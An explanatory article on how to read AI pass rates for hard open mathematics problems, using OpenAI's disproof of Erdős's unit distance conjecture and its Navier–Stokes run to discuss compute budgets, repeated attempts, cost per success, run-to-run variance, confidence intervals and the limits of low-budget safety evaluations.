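# Reading pass rates for AI systems on hard open problems

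## What a pass rate on an open problem reports

An AI system's pass rate on a task is the share of its attempts that succeed. Developers have long used pass rates to score models on exams and programming tests with known answers. They now also publish them for research problems that nobody had solved before. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. It also published a chart of how often its models succeed on that problem at different amounts of computation. At the largest amount, about half of the attempts succeed.

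### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the problem with nine dots and a unit of one inch. The dots form eight such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

With many points, a finer grid does better still, because diagonals start to count. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* works through a grid whose neighboring points are 1/5 of a unit apart. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside that grid has four partners at distance one along the axes and eight more on diagonals, three steps one way and four the other. That makes 12 partners, against four in the plain grid. Erdős adjusted the spacing to the number of points and reached about

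$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the count outpaces n only barely. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In symbols, the maximum would be $n^{1+o(1)}$, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero. The best upper limit that anyone had proved, of order $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984 and is far higher, which left plenty of room for Erdős to be wrong.

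The model disproved Erdős's conjecture by proving that for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes ($n^{0.014}$ reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹), but any fixed positive δ is enough to disprove the conjecture. The model replaced Erdős's square grid with grids in many dimensions, taken from algebraic number theory and projected onto the plane.

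### How OpenAI came to measure a success rate

OpenAI tried a new general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics, on what it calls "a collection of Erdős problems" to see whether the model could contribute to research. This problem was in the collection, but nobody at OpenAI had singled it out. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, three of the researchers, Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen, describe the collection as a selected subset of the Erdős problems and recall testing two different internal models at the time.

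*LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), from the energy-policy group EPRINC, reprints the prompt. It stated the problem precisely, required a complete solution and suggested no line of research. The model could browse the web and run Python code. According to the podcast, the first thing it did online was look up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary.

The researchers got the disproof about two weeks before the announcement. They first had a model check the argument, which seemed plausible, and then took it to two mathematicians at the company, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. According to the OpenAI Podcast, Sawhney first called it definitely wrong, later gave it a 50% chance, and accepted it after neither he nor Sellke could find a mistake. OpenAI then approached outside experts. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine of those experts (Alon, Bloom and colleagues),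 gives their views on what the result means and a shorter proof that they checked themselves.

OpenAI measured how often its models find a proof only after the first proof had passed its checks. Measuring a problem after an attempt is known to have succeeded favors a high pass rate. Strictly speaking, the problem was no longer open during the measured attempts, because OpenAI already had a proof that the public had not seen. But the models are very unlikely to have found the solution online, since the chart and the proof were published together.

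### The terms

An *open problem* is a research question with no known solution at the time of the attempt. Erdős's conjecture was open until May 2026. The true growth rate of the maximum, which lies between $n^{1.014}$ and $n^{4/3}$, was still unknown on the day of the announcement.

An *attempt* is one independent run of an AI system on one problem, from a fresh start until the system gives a final answor exhausts its budget. A researcher who pastes the conjecture into 20 new sessions and does not intervene in any makes 20 attempts. If 10 sessions end in a correct proof, the *pass rate* on that problem is 10/20, or 50%. A pass rate is meaningful only when reported with the problem or list of problems it was measured on.

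*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a model uses far more test-time compute when it writes a million tokens before answering than when it writes a thousand. The *budget* is the limit on one attempt, in tokens, dollars or hours, such as $100.

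A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated tries or other copies of itself. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an elaborate scaffold that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries partial results, objections and failed ideas from one round to the next. Without internet access, it worked on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds, which count as one attempt, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. In OpenAI's original run, researchers gave the model the question and it answered, using the web and Python but no such scaffold.

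The *verifier* is whatever decides that an answer is correct. It can be a person, a test program, another model or a proof checker. OpenAI, for example, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the number theory in it. *Lean* is a programming language for mathematical proofs that lets a computer check every step, but writing a proof in it can take a lot of work. According to the research group Epoch AI, the unit distance proof filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was longer mostly because it had to derive from scratch one deep theorem that the paper could cite.

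### What the chart covers

The chart plots success rate against test-time compute. OpenAI introduces it in one sentence, as a study of "the success rate of our models on this problem" with varying amounts of that compute. On the OpenAI Podcast, one researcher gives the rate at the top of the curve as "almost 50%" and another as "around 50% of the time". Understanding AI, which is independent of OpenAI, also says the internal model succeeds only half of the time at the maximum token budget. The rate rises with the budget, so "about half" applies at the maximum and overstates the rate at smaller budgets.

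It is less clear which model or models achieved this success rate. OpenAI writes of "our models", while the researchers and Understanding AI refer to one model. Two internal models were in testing, so the plural could be literal or loose wording. The text of the announcement does not include either model's name.

That text also omits the number of attempts behind each point. Ten successes in 20 attempts and 500 in 1,000 both come to 50%, but the second is much stronger evidence. OpenAI also doesn't explain there how it graded the attempts. The outside mathematicians examined one argument, so someone or something else had to grade the rest. OpenAI doesn't give the number of problems in the collection there either.

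The price of the largest budget is also unknown. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, calls the budget of the original run "dirt cheap" but gives no number. His only dollar figures, a rough guess of $1,000 to $100,000, are for getting the same result from a different model, GPT-5.5, inside a scaffold. The newsletter Latent Space put "under $1000" in the headline of *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026), but its text said that this figure and a running time of under 32 hours were speculation. EPRINC then reported about 32 hours and roughly $1,000 as facts. Even if the guess is right, it covers only the run that found the proof, and the attempts at the largest budget on the chart may have cost much more.

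Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that the model was not available to the public, so outsiders could not fill these gaps by repeating the measurement. According to Scientific American, outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning at the time of the announcement, not its original output. This doesn't cast doubt on the proof, which can be checked without the model, but readers have to take the pass rate on trust.

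The pass-rate curve is still useful. A lone proof shows only that the chance of success is above zero, and Understanding AI points out that OpenAI could have run the problem many times before a proof appeared. Given the chart, a fluke is unlikely, at least at the top budget. We don't know where the original run sits on the curve, so we don't know the odds of that success. A curve is also better than the single score that developers usually publish. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores hide what a model can do, because performance increasingly depends on how much computation it gets.

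### Three readings of "half"

OpenAI measured only how often its model (or models) solved this problem, which was in about half of the attempts with the largest budget. When a researcher on the podcast says the model "can get almost 50% correct", he means that almost half of the attempts were fully correct, not that the proofs were half right.

Readers easily slide from there to the claim that the model solves half of such problems. Write $p_i$ for the pass rate on problem i. The unit distance problem is number 90 in the catalog of Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps online, so the chart gives $p_{90}$ at various budgets. The pass rate over a list of N problems is an average,

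$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N},$$

and one term says very little about it. Suppose the list has 100 problems, the model solves one of them in half its attempts, and nobody reports on the other 99. If it always fails on those, the average is 0.5%. If it always succeeds, the average is 99.5%. The chart is compatible with both, and with everything in between.

OpenAI ran its model on a whole collection of problems, so it presumably knows something about the rates for the others, but it published the rate for only one. Epoch AI describes AI solutions announced in this way as "a numerator without a denominator". Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who contributed to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, similarly complains that the result does not show all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

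Erdős problems also vary too much in difficulty to form much of a category. A researcher on the OpenAI Podcast describes some as questions Erdős might have asked after lunch, while others have occupied specialists for decades. In April 2026 Bloom drew up a top ten, partly because a run of AI solutions to much easier problems had led people to assume that the whole catalog was trivial. The list included the unit distance problem. A rate of one half on a problem from that list might suggest higher rates on easier ones, but the chart can't confirm this, because problems that are easier for people aren't necessarily easier for a model.

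The third reading is that the model is half as good as an expert. This follows only if experts would solve the problem every time under comparable conditions. If they succeeded in 5% of their attempts, the model would be ten times as good by this measure. Nobody knows the expert rate, and the evidence is mixed. Noga Alon of Princeton, the first author of the remarks, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem, and in 80 years none of them solved it. By that record the model is far ahead. Yet most of them thought Erdős was right and probably tried to prove it. Wood thinks that if a group like the one that wrote the remarks had looked for a counterexample, it would have found one in about the time that group spent on the model's proof. She may well be right, but such an attempt would have been very different from the ones that failed, because it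 would have had the right specialists in one group and a reason to look for a counterexample. No one has measured how often it would work.

A pass rate on an open problem depends on the budget, the number of attempts, and the verifier used to judge them. Evaluators also choose the problems and, unless they commit to a list before the first attempt, which results to announce. Crediting the new model with the success requires testing what older models and better scaffolds can do on the same problem, and comparing it with mathematicians requires measuring their performance too.

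## The compute budget and how the rate depends on it

Evaluators have to decide when an attempt stops, and may cap tokens, dollars, hours or the number of copies of a model that run at once. These limits don't convert neatly into one another, and the same cap can allow very different amounts of work from two models, or from one model in two scaffolds.

### What a budget holds fixed

Evaluators differ in which tokens they count toward a cap. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) counts only what the model writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counts what the model reads. A model that uses tools typically rereads its earlier work at every step, so 10 million total tokens may contain far fewer than 10 million tokens of new reasoning.

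Models also differ in how much they write. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each model up to 131,072 tokens per answer on competition mathematics. The average attempt cost 17.5 cents with GLM-5, at $3.20 per million output tokens, and 10.3 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million. GLM-5 therefore wrote about ten times as much as Opus, but it solved 65% of the problems while Opus solved 95%.

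A dollar cap puts such models on one scale, but the amount of compute it buys changes with prices. DeepSeek charges about half as much off-peak, and an unreleased model has no public price. It also matters which costs count toward the cap. Yang and colleagues count the cost of every call to the model, including calls in which it criticizes its own answers or chooses among them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, argues that the total should ideally include all other costs, such as those of the experiments an agent runs.

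The number of tokens a system can write within a time limit depends on the speed of the hardware and the number of copies running, which the time limit does not cap. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Dmitry Rybin (2026) takes 50 tokens per second as a typical speed. At that speed, one copy writes 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, and 100 copies write three million.

### Ways to spend it

The simplest use of a larger budget is longer reasoning. The model keeps extending one line of work, so each step can build on earlier ones. Eventually the text exceeds what the model can read at once. McFadyen and colleagues handled this by having the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The other limit is time, because the steps must run one after another. In his Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) notes that OpenAI's o1 model worked for seconds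 and o3 for minutes, while scaffolds now run for days or weeks.

Parallel attempts are faster than one long chain of reasoning, but Brown calls them less compute-efficient. Many copies of the system start from scratch on the same problem, and a verifier or selection rule picks an answer. The copies can't use one another's discoveries, and many may repeat the same work.

Rounds of proposing and checking add a critic. One copy writes a proof, another (or the same one) looks for errors, and the first revises. Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for whether this pays. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

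$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

Suppose a poor critic repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of correct ones. If the model starts at 80%, revision lowers its pass rate by 14 percentage points. If it starts at 5%, revision adds 8.5 points, because there are few correct answers to spoil. First attempts at open problems nearly always fail, so even weak checking can help.

A scaffold can also prompt different copies to try different approaches, such as probability theory for one and algebraic number theory for another. This extends the search beyond the approach that most copies would try first.

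The costs multiply when a scaffold combines these methods. Rybin prices 60,000 tokens of reasoning by GPT-5.5 at $1.80. Running ten copies for ten rounds of two such calls, on each of ten lines of attack, takes 2,000 calls and costs $3,600. (Rybin's note gives $360, an arithmetic slip.) If the whole run produces one final answer, it still counts as a single attempt.

### Ten thousand agents, one attempt

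OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 used all four methods at a much larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds in finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided its agents (copies of a model equipped with tools) into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

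OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It also used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and fed those ideas back in new prompts. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that flows can break down under a smooth outside force. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

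The work on Navier–Stokes counts as one attempt rather than 10,000, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and so did not succeed or fail independently. One success in one attempt leaves the pass rate almost unknown, since a method with a pass rate of only 20% would still produce that result one time in five. Even counting it as one attempt is generous, because OpenAI's staff redirected the work partway through. Anyone repeating it would have to decide whether the Euler solution and the staff's decisions are part of the method.

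The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost is unknown, but OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Twenty attempts at Navier–Stokes would cost about $130 million at Astra's price and would give only a rough pass rate.

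The run that solved the unit distance problem was far smaller than the Navier–Stokes attempt. OpenAI released 120 pages of summarized reasoning from it. Rybin assumes that the original was 20 times as long, which gives at most two million tokens, or $100 at $50 per million. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even if it is ten times too low, the Navier–Stokes attempt would still be thousands of times larger.

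### Ten small attempts or one large one

Suppose an attempt on a problem succeeds 5% of the time. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. One attempt with ten times the budget uses the same total compute, but its chance of success may be higher or lower than 40%.

Hasan and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a proof into two stages, finding a workable strategy and carrying it out. They divide the budget into equal blocks. Let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block, if the model has not found one already, and let ε(ℓ) be the chance of completing the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the block in which the strategy appears. A single attempt of K blocks then succeeds with probability

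$$s(K) = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1-\alpha)^{j}\,\varepsilon(K-j).$$

Each term covers the case in which the model first finds a strategy in block j + 1, which leaves K − j blocks, including that one, to carry it out. Three hypothetical models illustrate this. Each succeeds in 5% of one-block attempts, so each has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten separate attempts.

| Chance of finding a strategy per block | Chance of completing the proof | One attempt of ten blocks |
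|---|---|---|
| 5% | Certain within the same block | 40% |
| 10% | 50% in one block, certain in two | 63% |
| 10% | 50%, however long the model continues | 33% |

One long attempt works better than several short ones when the short ones find a good idea but reach their length limit before finishing it. If the model instead tends to get stuck on an idea it can't complete, short attempts work better because each fresh start gives it another chance.

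Real models differ in the same way. Hasan and colleagues gave four models 57 olympiad problems, each with a sketch of a working strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block of 200,000 tokens and 168 within eight blocks, so a larger budget helped it little once it had a strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Without a sketch, always extending an unfinished attempt worked better than always starting over for Opus and GPT-5.4, but worse for GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

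The benefit of splitting a token budget across several runs also depends on the kind of problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the long run solved 42% of the questions, and 61% were solved by at least one of the ten shorter runs. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%. The ten runs did better on FrontierMath only when the total reached nine or ten million tokens, and three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so small differences there mean little.

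By contrast, *OProver* (2026), a study of a system that writes formal proofs, found that running more chains of revisions worked better than running longer ones on university competition problems where each chain succeeded 5–11% of the time. But on the unit distance problem, Rybin compared OpenAI's chart with the gains that repeated sampling would give and found that longer reasoning did better. So a low pass rate doesn't by itself show that many short attempts are better than fewer long ones.

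Parallel agents can also share notes as they work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks that a program could score, such as writing fast code and formalizing mathematics. They compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten teams of ten whose members shared notes. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for six hours, the same number of agent-hours, gained 5.4 points.

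### The cost of a success

A higher pass rate may not be worth its price. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/p independent attempts to get a success. The expected cost of a success is therefore

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare models. The ratio can also be used to choose the best budget for one model on one problem. The table below uses invented pass rates and assumes that every attempt spends its whole budget.

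| Budget per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per success | Cost per success if checking each attempt costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| $30 | 6% | $500 | $3,833 |
| $100 | 25% | $400 | $1,200 |
| $300 | 45% | $667 | $1,111 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $2,400 |

The pass rate is highest at $1,000, but a success is cheapest at $100. On a chart with ordinary axes, one can find this budget by drawing a line from the origin to each point on the curve. The steepest line leads to the lowest cost per success. For a smooth curve p(c), that point satisfies

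$$p'(c) = \frac{p(c)}{c}.$$

A larger budget is worthwhile as long as the pass rate grows by a larger percentage than the budget. From $30 to $100, the budget grows by a factor of 3.3 and the pass rate by a factor of 4.2. From $100 to $300, the budget triples but the pass rate less than doubles.

The last column shows why the calculation should include checking. If an expert has to read every proposed proof, cheap attempts with a low pass rate waste the expert's time, and the best budget rises to $300.

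The formula also needs the pass rate for the particular problem, not an average over a list. Suppose a model always solves half the problems on a list and never solves the rest. The compute needed for a success is c on the problems it solves and infinite on the others, but putting the average rate of 50% into the formula gives 2c for every problem.

Without a price for the unit distance attempts, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the cost per success. The pass rate of "about half" at the top of the curve may well come from a budget where each success costs more than it would at a smaller budget.

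### How the rate grows, and where it flattens

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets well above the usual ones. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each gain below is an average over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain |
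|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The models' gains on FrontierMath varied widely, with a reported spread of 11 points around the average, almost as large as the average gain. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest of the six, leveled off early, while the later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, which the researchers took from earlier tests of ten models, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens.

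These runs were more forgiving than most attempts on open problems. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. In half the runs of the main experiment, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. A proof checker can give similar feedback on an open problem, but only to a system that writes formal proofs.

Charts of such results usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains, a straight line on such a chart means each further gain of the same size takes exponentially more compute. The FrontierMath gain took up to nine million extra tokens per run. If the line continued, the next gain of the same size would take another 90 million.

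Pass rates level off with less compute on easy problems. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), 19 open models reached their limits on school-level mathematics with much less compute than on harder competition and science questions. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra reasoning can also lower accuracy, and it starts to do so earlier on easier problems.

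The pass rate also flattens with more parallel attempts. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 50 independent agents achieved 81–100% of the gain that 100 achieved. A single large team scored lower on all four tasks with 100 agents than with 64.

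A bigger budget can also lower accuracy because of how the scaffold uses it. On programming tasks, Yang and colleagues had each of five models write three programs and then choose one. Accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with a single answer at a quarter of the token allowance. Much of the drop came from cases where the model failed to return a usable choice. When the researchers rescored the same runs using the first available program in those cases, accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with a single answer.

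MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that newer models score higher and can use larger budgets before the gains stop, though the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A limit measured on a 2025 model is therefore weak evidence about the limit for a model from late 2026.

Researchers can draw a curve of pass rate against budget in two ways. They can give every run the largest budget and record when each one first succeeds, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or they can make separate runs at each budget. METR warns that the two methods may give different results. A model told it has a million tokens may use a quicker approach than one told it has ten million. OpenAI's description of the unit distance chart fits either method.

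### The case for plotting scores against compute

Brown thinks that evaluators should stop reporting single scores, and writes in his slides that "Score vs Compute/Time is the right way to eval". One of his reasons is that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive run now shows what many people may soon be able to do and gives everyone else time to prepare.

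METR's analysis supports him where scores keep rising with spending. Where scores level off at a modest cost, METR considers a single score fine, as it would be for HealthBench in the table above. But an evaluator has to measure scores at several levels of spending to find out which case applies.

The obvious objection is cost. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, the blogger joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that would each take a person hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor, while AI runs on them cost a few dollars at most. joelbkr wants larger budgets but concedes that many attempts on many tasks quickly become expensive. At $10,000 per attempt, 100 attempts at one problem cost $1 million. Recording when each run succeeds gives the pass rates at smaller budgets for no extra money, but it doesn't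 reduce the cost of measuring the rate at the largest budget.

A curve is also less useful when the developer keeps the budget secret. Readers can see that more compute helped, but they can't compare the model with another at the same price or judge whether anyone else could afford to reproduce the result. Disclosing the budget would fix this, but developers may resist for commercial reasons.

Extrapolation is harder to fix. A rising line may not continue past the last measured point. Anyone who extended the early part of the curve for Wang and colleagues' single teams would have been misled. Even careful forecasts over a short range can miss. Hasan and colleagues used shorter runs to predict that Muse Spark would succeed in 78.5 of 171 trials when it split its budget into four attempts, but it succeeded in 93. Brown writes that, for a system that works for months, the only sure way to know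 what it will do after a month is to run it for a month.

Despite these objections, a single score is no more informative than a curve. But they limit how far up the curve an evaluator can practically measure, and any rate given beyond that point is a forecast.

### What a low score means for safety testing

Developers and governments test whether models could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Brown says these tests typically run on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million, more than 100,000 times as much.

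Such a gap can matter through repetition alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one of every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $100. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who spends $10 million can make 100,000 attempts and has a more than 99.99% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker often can, because a working attack gives access to the target. Success would be much harder to recognize for a biological weapon.

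Longer attempts widen the gap further. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded zero successes however often the evaluators repeated it.

Such caps affect the longest tasks first, because models also tend to use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster.

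AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with compute. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A curve that has leveled off is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, and they caution that weak gains with it don't rule out larger ones with better tools or a different division of compute.

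## How much repeated attempts at one problem vary

A model can solve a problem in one attempt and fail in the next, even with a fixed budget. This happens often when its pass rate is about half. Because of this variation, a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. It also means that a model may be good enough for someone who needs one success but useless to someone who needs every attempt to succeed.

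### Why identical attempts end differently

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory two attempts are identical.

Repeated attempts at one problem can differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-ranked token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Rounding errors depend on how the hardware splits up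 the work and which requests it processes together, and a tiny change can affect which token ranks highest.

Two attempts at temperature 0 had identical first 93 tokens. Then one attempt planned to "search" for the relevant code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, and its fix worked.

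Nearly all attempts diverge early, including those that end the same way, so most differences in wording probably don't matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that call software tools. When the agents used a similar sequence of tools across runs, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details that agents passed to the tools had no clear relation to success. This fits the idea that the choice of approach matters more than its wording, although harder tasks could cause both varied sequences and wrong answers. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, results likewise varied most between runs on tasks that involve several applications and so require more decisions.

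On an open problem, one early choice can decide whether an attempt succeeds. For example, an attempt that only tries to prove the unit distance conjecture can't succeed, because the conjecture is false.

Attempts also fail for technical reasons. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers and had three models attempt each one 20 times. GPT-5.5 returned an answer in only 1,389 of its 2,000 attempts, and 1,043 of those answers were correct. Its pass rate was therefore 52% across all attempts and 75% across those with an answer.

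An attempt that exhausts its budget counts as a failure, but one interrupted by a server outage is no evidence about the model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) leaves interrupted attempts out of its counts. Rerunning every timeout is riskier. If a model times out because a problem is hard, each rerun gives it an extra attempt that the pass rate doesn't count.

Using a model as a grader also adds variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) regraded the same saved attempts three times, and two models' scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Repeating the attempts themselves gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for the same models, though the settings were not always the same.

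### What "half" is compatible with

The simplest model treats attempts as tosses of a biased coin. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. The probability of exactly c successes in n attempts is then

$$\binom{n}{c}\,p^{c}(1-p)^{n-c},$$

where $\binom{n}{c}$ is the number of ways to choose which c attempts succeed.

The observed rate c/n is an estimate of p, and a 95% confidence interval gives the values of p that the result doesn't rule out. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) applies an exact method, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, to repeated runs of coding agents. For 5 successes in 10 attempts, the method gives an interval from 18.7% to 81.3%. If p were 18.7%, 5 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, as would 5 or fewer if p were 81.3%.

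| Successes | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many attempts. OpenAI didn't state how many attempts its "about half" is based on, so readers can't tell which row applies. The intervals also account only for chance variation, so a grader that accepts wrong proofs would shift the whole interval upward without widening it.

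Small samples can make two problems look more different than they are. Adamczewski and Bloom report 6 successes in 6 attempts on one Erdős problem and 1 in 3 on another, but the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, 54–100% and 1–91%, overlap widely. Comparing two models on the same problem requires even larger samples.

### When every attempt fails

If a model fails n times out of n, the estimate of its pass rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The chance of n failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

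$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation 3/n works for larger n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3%. After ten it is 26%, and after three it is still 63%, so a model that solves a problem more than half the time can still fail three times in a row.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed all eight attempts at 83 of 128 programming tasks. Two modified versions of the agent then made 664 further attempts at those 83 tasks and succeeded ten times, solving seven of the tasks at least once. The modifications may not explain these successes. The original agent might also have solved a few of those tasks with more attempts, since a task with a pass rate of 10% goes unsolved in eight attempts 43% of the time.

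### Stopping at the first success

Someone who wants a proof naturally stops after finding one. A pass rate calculated from those attempts, such as one in four when the fourth attempt succeeded, overstates the true rate on average.

Suppose the true rate is 10%. One time in ten, the first attempt succeeds and the reported rate is 100%. That case alone contributes 10 percentage points to the average report. Another 9% of the time the second attempt is the first to succeed, which gives a report of 50% and adds 4.5 points. In general, if T is the number of attempts up to and including the first success, the average of 1/T is

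$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{p(1-p)^{t-1}}{t} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

For a true rate of 10%, the average report is about 26%. For 1% it is 4.7%, and for 50% it is 69%.

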